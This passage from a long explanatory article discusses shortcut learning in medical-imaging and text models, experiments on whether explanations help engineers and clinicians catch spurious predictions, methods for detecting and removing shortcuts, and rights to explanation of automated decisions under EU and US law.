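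*Mask of Truth* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which researchers covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. They found strong evidence that the networks could rely on irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. Performance in detecting glaucoma from eye photographs showed no sign of this, but the researchers warn that a network may look at the right region and still use the wrong feature.

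Researchers now know about the problem but haven't always changed how they test models. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. They trained their network to rely mainly on the lungs, which should make it less dependent on markers at the edge of an image. But they trained and tested it on the same collection, which combines X-rays from several hospitals and countries. If the proportion of COVID-19 patients differs between those sources, a network could still make better predictions by recognising the source, since Zech and colleagues found that most parts of an image reveal where it was taken. The reported improvement, from 0.899 to 0.931 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, can't rule this out.

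Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists. The same test found no such differences in three collections assembled by medical professionals. The test covered only sharpness and contrast, so those three collections may contain other cues.

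### Lost accuracy and harm to people

None of these studies counted an injured patient. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme, DeGrave and colleagues worked with stored images, and nobody was going to treat a patient for avoiding beans. A drop in test accuracy harms someone only if an organisation uses the model, a wrong output changes a decision, and that decision leaves a person worse off:

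people harmed = extra errors × share that change a decision × share of those decisions that do harm

If a shortcut causes 500 extra errors, doctors act on a fifth of them, and a tenth of those decisions do harm, then ten people are harmed, but none are if doctors ignore the model. Many of the COVID-19 networks probably harmed few people because doctors rarely acted on their predictions. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of models fit for use in clinics a year into the pandemic, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

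The evidence comes somewhat closer to showing harm for a model that many American hospitals did use. The company Epic sold it to warn staff about sepsis. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model performed substantially worse in independent tests, which raised concerns about patient safety. Zhu, Gou and colleagues add that it missed many cases and gave so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them. They attribute this largely to training on old billing codes, which differ from the signs of sepsis that a doctor sees at the time. The data therefore suited the task poorly, but it isn't clear how much of the failure came from shortcuts.

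Reinke and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers measured the effect on patients. Systems designed to help doctors find growths in the bowel had done well on tests of detection. In a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, they led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures without helping doctors find more of the growths that matter. This left patients worse off, though nobody has shown that a spurious correlation was the cause.

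Very few documented injuries have been traced to a shortcut, but this is weak evidence that such injuries are rare. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that only about three of 41 randomised trials of machine learning (7%) gave details of the models' errors. A patient whom a model wrongly clears may go to another hospital, which has no reason to tell the first one. Even if the first hospital learns of the mistake, someone has to investigate the model to find out whether a shortcut caused it. Doctors also prevent some harm by noticing errors, but nobody knows how often.

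### Who can safely ignore the problem

Someone who needs only a total, like the manager at hospital A who ordered medicine, can often rely on a shortcut. Suppose a manager orders antibiotics for both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and expects 1,000 chest X-rays from each next week. From the rates in the pneumonia study, she can predict that 342 + 12 = 354 images will show signs of pneumonia, without looking at any of them. If she is wrong, she will find out within days and have a few boxes too many or too few.

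Her forecast depends on conditions at the two hospitals staying the same. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling software also raised the rate by counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. If the hospital began X-raying more outpatients, or its radiologists mentioned pneumonia less often, her forecast would be too high.

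She also needs feedback that doesn't depend on the model's own decisions. The lender in the earlier example never finds out that 70 of the 100 people it refused would have repaid, so it can't detect that mistake from its records of failed loans. A hospital would have the same problem if it did no further tests on patients a model had cleared.

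## Do explanations help people catch spurious predictions?

Explanations can help people find shortcuts that a hospital's own records don't reveal. If a network labels an X-ray as pneumonia because of a metal marker beside the patient, an explanation that highlights the marker would expose the fault, provided someone notices the marker and understands what it means. Experiments suggest that people often don't notice such cues, especially if they look at one prediction at a time and don't already suspect a particular cue.

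### How explanations point to a cue

To make the simplest kind of saliency map, software calculates how much the network's score for a label, S, would change if each pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

These maps tend to look speckled, so the SmoothGrad method adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. A simple map can also miss a strong cue. If a marker has already pushed the score close to its maximum, a small change to the marker barely affects the score, so its pixels get low values. Integrated gradients, another method, reduces this problem by adding up the sensitivities as the image fades in from a blank one.

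If the map highlights a lung, the network may be responding to clouding from pneumonia or only to the sharpness of one scanner's images. The map can't pinpoint a slight blur across the whole background, because the blur isn't in any one place.

Feature-importance scores do a similar job for tables of data, in which every factor has a name. One common version shuffles the values of a single factor among the patients and measures how much worse the model does:

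importance = accuracy on the real records − accuracy after shuffling one factor

At the invented hospital A, the rule that labels patients by their scanner is 90% accurate. Shuffling the scanner entries makes them useless, so accuracy falls to 50% and the scanner gets an importance of 40 percentage points. A doctor who saw that figure would know something was wrong. She couldn't get the same figure for a network that reads X-rays, because an image has no "scanner" column to shuffle.

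Importance scores can also miss a cue that is recorded twice. Suppose every patient scanned with the portable scanner is on the same ward, and a model predicts illness if the record shows either that scanner or that ward. If an engineer changes only one of these entries in such a patient's record, the prediction stays the same, so each entry seems unimportant even though the model uses nothing else.

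### Searching for an unknown cue

An engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays may not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether post hoc explanations would help someone in her position.

The researchers deliberately built defective networks, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For a network that estimated bone maturity from hand X-rays, they added a spurious cue by pasting a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as defective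 if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class paired with the cue, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared saliency maps on a scale of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. When the tag was in the hand X-ray, four saliency methods highlighted it, and their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that showed only the tag. But the maps for sound networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag therefore couldn't be sure that the network relied on it.

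The researchers compared maps for images that had no tag, to represent an engineer who doesn't know the cue. They concluded that the maps wouldn't alert her, but their figures don't show this so clearly. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the defective and sound networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no second network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

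Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept testing, a user supplies example images of a feature, such as hospital tags, and software measures how strongly the network's output responds to that feature. This method detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, and it raised no false alarms, but it struggled to detect the blur. The other kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It was also useful only to people who already knew which cue to look for.

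The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
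|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the defective model only when they had both a warning and the results of concept testing. Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Saliency maps and concept testing did this without lowering the sound model's rating, so they may have made people somewhat suspicious of the defective model in particular. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown. But people may overlook the evidence in an explanation even if it is enough to identify a defective model.

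### Doctors who receive biased advice

Doctors have less time than engineers to study a model, but they know more about the disease. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether this knowledge helps them catch spurious predictions. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions and looked at X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

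Without a model's advice, participants were 73.0% accurate. They then saw six cases with advice, and in three of these the advice came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap over each X-ray. This model's heatmaps clearly highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, a sign of age.

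The standard model raised doctors' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Heatmaps therefore seemed to reduce the loss by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval for this benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The experiment didn't show that heatmaps protect doctors from a biased model, but it also didn't rule out a useful benefit, since seven points would be more than half the loss.

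These averages give a rough idea of how much biased advice would cancel the benefit of good advice. If a share b of a doctor's cases came with biased advice and heatmaps, the average change in her accuracy would be:

4.4(1 − b) − 9.1b

This falls to zero when the share b is about 0.33 with heatmaps and about 0.20 without them. The figures could be quite different in a hospital, where doctors can examine the patient and ask colleagues.

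Jabbour thinks explanations are difficult to use because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. When an explanation highlights the ribs, a doctor has to realise that the colours show what affected the score, work out that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age, and then decide how far to discount its advice. She might instead find the highlighting reassuring.

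Other experiments with doctors also give limited support to saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having low risk of bias.

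A positive result may also mean only that explanations make advice more persuasive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study used only cases where the advice was correct. Anything that made participants more willing to accept the advice would have raised their accuracy, and the same explanations might have done harm when the advice was wrong. Researchers can test for blind acceptance by including false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test in ten cases. The researchers shuffled how much each factor was said to contribute to the recommended dose, without telling the doctors.

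### Do people notice errors in a readable model?

An inherently interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful, but users may still overlook information the model shows them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two factors or eight. Some could see the weight on each factor, while others saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same predictions for all the apartments shown except one unusual apartment.

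People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on typical apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model as a black box, although they would usually have been more accurate if they had followed them more closely.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the bad prediction, on average, than people who couldn't. The effect was small. The reported statistics imply that showing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the prediction, and about 3% in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

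Two more experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In one, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A hospital might therefore help its doctors more by warning them about unusual patients than by showing them every weight in a model.

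This is evidence against expecting people to check a model while they use it. It is much weaker evidence against Rudin's case for readable models, since experts can study such a model before anyone relies on it. The researchers who found the asthma rule were reviewing a model and had time to ask doctors what the rule meant, whereas the participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople estimating prices.

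### Comparing explanations across a dataset

Developers can also compare explanations for thousands of images at once. Delzer and Bender describe a method for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. For the horse photographs with a copyright notice, software would make a heatmap for every photograph and group similar heatmaps. The heatmaps in most groups might highlight the horse's body, but those in one group would highlight the same corner. A person who opened the photographs in that group would see the notice.

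SpRAy can find the notice without anyone suspecting it beforehand. It can succeed where the engineer failed because it searches the data from which the network learned the shortcut, and that data must contain the cue. It works less well for a cue with no fixed location, such as a slight colour change from a different scanner.

*Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes Reveal2Revise, a four-step framework for detecting shortcuts and correcting them. For example, in some collections of skin photographs, sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless marks. A network trained on these photographs to detect skin cancer may learn that a plaster means the patient is healthy.

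First, the developers look for unusual groups of explanations or unusual patterns inside the network, and a dermatologist confirms that the plaster has no medical relevance. Second, they work out how the network represents plasters. They compare the values of its neurons for photographs with and without a plaster, and find the direction, h, in which the values differ. Every photograph x then gets a bias score:

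bias score = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of neuron values for that photograph. With two neurons and a direction of (0.8, 0.6), a photograph with values of (5, 1) scores 4.6 and one with values of (1, 1) scores 1.4. People check the photographs with the highest scores first, correct any wrong labels and recalculate the direction, so an expert doesn't need to inspect the whole collection. They can also use the direction to locate the plaster within each picture.

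In the third step, the developers alter the network so that it depends less on the plaster, for instance by penalising sensitivity to that direction during further training, and then test it again. Pahde and colleagues report that this approach reduced the effect of both planted and naturally occurring cues in several kinds of network, on tasks that involved detecting skin cancer, gut abnormalities, enlarged hearts and heart disease.

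The software can't determine whether a cue is legitimate. A dermatologist's ink mark on the skin has some medical meaning, although it doesn't cause cancer. A network may also represent the colours of a dangerous mole much as it represents natural differences in skin tone, so removing one could make it worse at recognising the other.

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under difficult conditions, with few images and a strong spurious correlation that also appeared in the data used to choose between versions of the network. The three methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which software changes an image as little as possible until the network's answer flips. If adding a copyright notice changes the answer from "cow" to "horse", developers can see that the network relies on the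 notice, and they can add the altered image to the training data with its correct label. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced this method, so a test by another group would be valuable.

Most of the other methods required labels showing which images contained the cue. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and SpRAy did not reliably supply the labels when the features were complex or very few images broke the pattern. Having few images that broke the pattern also made it hard to tell whether a correction had worked. If a developer compares versions of a model on only five such images, one mistake changes the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

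### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many they made. If someone tests 200 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will pass by chance.

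*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining models has the same problem and some worse ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found internal values that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values could also identify positive reviews to some extent, and the same correction doesn't always remove results like this. A random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so another program may still be able to recover the sentiment.

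Researchers looking for shortcuts could easily make the same mistake. If they can read a patient's sex from the internal values of an X-ray network, the information may simply have passed through from the image. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If researchers can read the patient's sex 75% of the time from the trained network and 70% of the time from the random one, training can explain only the extra five percentage points. Earlier research found that some saliency maps also remain plausible when the weights are random.

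The paper calls this comparison a low bar, because an explanation that passes it may be one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. For example, for the model with duplicate entries for scanner and ward, "it uses the scanner" and "it uses the ward" both fit the records in which the two entries always agree. Researchers would have to change the entries separately and together to find out what the model does.

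*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for such claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning it holds on repeated runs and for inputs unlike the original ones. It should also be predictive, meaning people can use it to anticipate failures.

They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the translation is masculine. It may detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it may detect men, which wouldn't. The researcher can't tell which from the training data, but can test the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male teachers. If the neuron is inactive for male teachers,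 the claim that it detects men is false.

Lee and colleagues also give an example of interpretation helping to fix errors. A network graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first identifying features that doctors had chosen, such as signs of joint damage, and then using only those features to assign a grade. When experts corrected the features it had misidentified, its grading improved significantly. This approach requires experts to choose and label suitable features for each new task.

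Researchers can use an interpretation to choose which test of a model's behaviour to try, since there are far too many possible tests to run them all. The test can then show whether the interpretation was right. This answers a sceptic who objects that interpretations add nothing if each one must pass such a test.

### Finding shortcuts without explaining an output

Some methods don't need explanations of individual outputs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in models that classify text. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In a well-known dataset for this task, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. If a third of the other pairs were contradictions, about 59% of pairs with "never" would be. A model could learn to use the word as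 a shortcut, but the statistic alone doesn't show that it has.

In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns such as "contains the word *never*". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that can check every example for it. Software keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then tests whether the classifier is unusually likely to choose the wrong label when the pattern suggests it. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier becomes less confident of the suspected label, the pattern was probably affecting its output.

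Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts in BERT, but only six in a related model, RoBERTa, trained on the same data. A list of correlations in the dataset would not have revealed this difference, because it would have been identical for both models. Retraining the last layer on balanced examples raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test designed so that such shortcuts fail. On a task of judging whether reviews were positive, the method confirmed no shortcuts, and attempts to correct for the unconfirmed patterns didn't help. The absence of confirmed shortcuts there is reassuring, because a method that always found something would be of little use. But BERT and RoBERTa are old models, and the result depends on language models editing text without changing its meaning.

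Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, examine the weights instead. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. When they fine-tuned a model on financial advice from right-leaning users of Reddit, its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. The advice covered many subjects, such as pensions and mortgages, while the political slant was much the same throughout. They reasoned that the strongest single direction in which the weights changed would therefore reflect the slant. Under their assumptions, how closely it does so is at least:

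1 − 2T / (S√r) − sampling error

A value of 1 would be a perfect match. S is the strength of the spurious signal, T is the strength of the task signal, and r is roughly the number of distinct subjects in the task. If S is ten times T and r is 16, the match is at least 0.95 before accounting for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning while blocking changes in that direction, which more than halved the political drift and improved the financial advice. But the formula gives no useful guarantee when the cue is weak compared with the task, and someone still has to judge whether the direction represents something unwanted.

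### Which checks suit which audience

The choice of check depends on what people suspect and how much access they have to the model and its data.

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | A visible cue in the present case | The user overlooks the cue, or the explanation highlights something the model doesn't use | A clinician or other user with training |
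| Explanations compared across a dataset | A cue that nobody suspected | The cue is rare or has no fixed location | A developer or researcher with access to the model and data |
| External validation | Lower accuracy in a new place | The shortcut works there too | A buyer or regulator |
| Tests by subgroup | Poor results for people who lack the usual cue | Nobody thinks of the right subgroup, or it has too few members | A developer, buyer or regulator |
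| Edited inputs | Whether the output depends on a suspected cue | The edit is unrealistic or changes something else | A developer, or an auditor who can run the model |

For a hospital buyer, external validation is usually a better starting point than a saliency map, because it measures the accuracy she is paying for. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes research on 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. When researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer's machines or made with a different procedure, the models' score fell by an average of 0.05 on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1. A buyer could act on this figure without knowing why the score fell, but the developer would need to know why to repair the model. Comparing explanations across the two sets of scans might suggest a reason.

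Testing subgroups separately can expose a shortcut that works well for most patients, but results from small subgroups are imprecise. If a network detects 10 of 20 collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, its true detection rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A buyer may have to combine records from several hospitals to get a useful estimate.

Explanations need the same checks as predictions. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. It compared how reliable the explanations were for surgeons who had operated on prostate glands of different sizes. The explanations were more reliable for one group at the first hospital, equally reliable for both at the second, and more reliable for the other group at the third. Someone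 who checked them only at the first hospital would have been wrong about which group got the more reliable explanations at the third.

An auditor who can't see a company's model weights or training data can still test the model by submitting pairs of inputs that differ only in a suspected cue. Clinicians rarely have time for such tests, but they can ask whether someone else has done them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* suggests that they ask whether researchers studied patients like theirs, what the model was compared with, and what happens when it is wrong. A patient usually has no access to the model and knows only her own case, so she depends on others to run these checks and tell her the results.

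## What explanation is owed to a person a model decides about?

When a model turns down a person's loan application, she usually can't inspect the model, but she can ask the lender for its reasons. Whether the answer is good depends on what she wants to do with it.

### What a refused applicant may want

A loan applicant may want to contest an error. Perhaps the lender's records show €20,000 of debt that isn't hers, because somebody merged her file with that of another customer with the same name. To find the error, she needs to see the information about her that went into the model. She also needs to know which details affected the result, because a wrong date of birth isn't worth an appeal if it made no difference. She doesn't need to know how the model works in general.

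If the facts are right and she wants a different result next time, she needs to know how her score would change if she paid off a debt or earned more, and whether the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies. A list of the factors that counted against her isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much each one would have to change, and she may not be able to change any of them.

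She may also want to know whether the refusal was justified. She would need evidence that people with debts like hers repay less often, that the association isn't spurious, and that the lender may lawfully use it. Lipton points out that the reasons for a decision can affect its legality, for example when an employer's choice depends directly or indirectly on race. Most of this evidence concerns the whole model and the lender's policy, so a regulator is often better placed to examine it than she is.

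High average accuracy provides none of these things. If a model is right about 92% of 10,000 applicants, she can't learn from that figure whether her file contains another woman's debt, or what she should change before she applies again. The figure is some evidence that the lender's policy is sensible, but it doesn't show that this refusal was sound. A second model could be equally accurate but make its 800 mistakes about different people. The two models would then disagree about 1,600 applicants, whose loans would depend on which model the lender happened to choose.

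### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to help affected people without explaining a model's internal workings. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different about them to change the result. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that they would have been offered one with an income of £45,000.

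An invented lender uses this rule, with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

It approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €20,000 scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the lender refuses her. Any of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls to €10,000 | 8 − 3 = 5 | €10,000, or 50% of her debt |
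| Income rises to €55,000 | 11 − 6 = 5 | €15,000, or 37.5% of her income |
| Income rises to €47,500 and debt falls to €15,000 | 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 | €7,500 of income and €5,000 of debt |

Each row gives a true reason for the refusal, and a lender that gives only one chooses which reason she hears. The choice matters if her file contains a mistake. Suppose it records a debt of €20,000, but she owes only €10,000. If the lender mentions the recorded debt, she will notice the error at once. If the lender tells her only that she needed an income of €55,000, she may spend years looking for a better-paid job when a letter correcting her file would have been enough.

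Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal explanation as the smallest change that would have led to the desired result. For this lender, software would look for altered facts x′ such that:

score(x′) ≥ 5, with the distance between x and x′ as small as possible

Here x stands for the facts in the application. Someone has to decide how to measure the distance. Reducing the debt is a smaller change than raising the income in euros, but a larger one in percentages. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open. They suggest that several different explanations will often be more helpful than one, and that the choice should depend partly on what the person can change. An explanation can also combine changes, since a higher income may require a new job.

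A lender can produce such explanations by running the model on altered applications, even if nobody understands how the model works. Anyone else who can run the model can check them. These explanations disclose less than the full formula would, though they may disclose more than a lender expects. An applicant could work out from the first two rows of the table alone that this lender gives a euro of debt one and a half times the weight of a euro of income.

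Counterfactual explanations are most useful to someone who wants a different result next time, but they don't guarantee one. If the lender raises its threshold to 6, the applicant could cut her debt to €10,000 as advised, score 5 and still be refused. She would need the lender to promise to honour the explanation for a certain period.

These explanations do little to justify a decision. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes only what a decision depended on, which need not reflect any cause in the world. They give the example of someone who considers a person trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. Likewise, if a lender's model favours morning applications, the lender could truthfully tell an evening applicant that it would have approved him before noon. He could use this explanation to get a loan, or to complain that the model relies on something irrelevant, but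 it wouldn't give him a good reason for the refusal.

### What European law requires

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

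One company often calculates a score that another acts on. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice held that automated credit scoring itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with someone.

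In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) does give people that right. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to CK, an Austrian woman, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected any further details.

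The Court ruled that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation wouldn't meet this standard. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

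The judges based this right mainly on the need to contest decisions, which people can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The right is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a decision was justified. A company could explain exactly how it used her address without showing that addresses predict whether people pay their bills.

Trade secrets may limit what she sees, but the company can't decide this alone. It has to give the material it considers protected to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute.

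The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to the Act. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who had read a model's score.

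BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. A statement that "an automated score formed part of our assessment" would describe the system's role but give the person nothing to challenge. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

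Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, though it isn't entirely clear whether people can use it yet. The Act became generally applicable on that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. Before those postponements, an Austrian consumer guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), had given the same date for Article 86.

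However, the rules that determine which of the systems in Annex III are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. For high-risk systems already in use before that date, the amended Article 111 generally applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Someone refused credit in 2028 by a private bank using a scoring model it installed in 2025 might therefore have no claim under Article 86. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. None of these dates affects a person's rights under the GDPR.

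### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender can't simply tell an applicant that her score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), a federal regulator, confirmed in a press release that these rules required companies to give specific reasons even when they relied on complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that the requirement applied even if the model was too complex for the lender itself to identify the reasons. In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick reasons on its sample forms that didn't accurately describe why they had refused someone.

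The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, an update from another law firm, reports that the regulator withdrew multiple guidance items on credit refusals that involve AI or complex models. The withdrawal doesn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. But applicants can no longer cite a current statement from the regulator that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving those reasons, and a court may have to decide the question without one.

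A specific reason may also be less informative than a counterfactual explanation. From "too much debt", the applicant in the invented example learns what counted against her, but not that paying off €10,000 would have changed the decision.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argued that critics often expect more transparency from algorithms than from people. Nobody can trace the events in a loan officer's brain that led him to refuse an applicant, yet most people would accept "her debts were too high" as an explanation. On this view, a similar statement should be enough when a model makes the decision.

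Lipton says that people's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. A loan officer might sincerely say he refused an applicant because of her debts when he was really put off by her accent.

This is a strong argument against requiring lenders to account for every weight in a model. The European ruling doesn't require that, and treats a full technical description as a poor explanation. The argument is much weaker against the duty to give reasons. Lenders already have that duty when people make the decisions, so exempting models would create a double standard in their favour.

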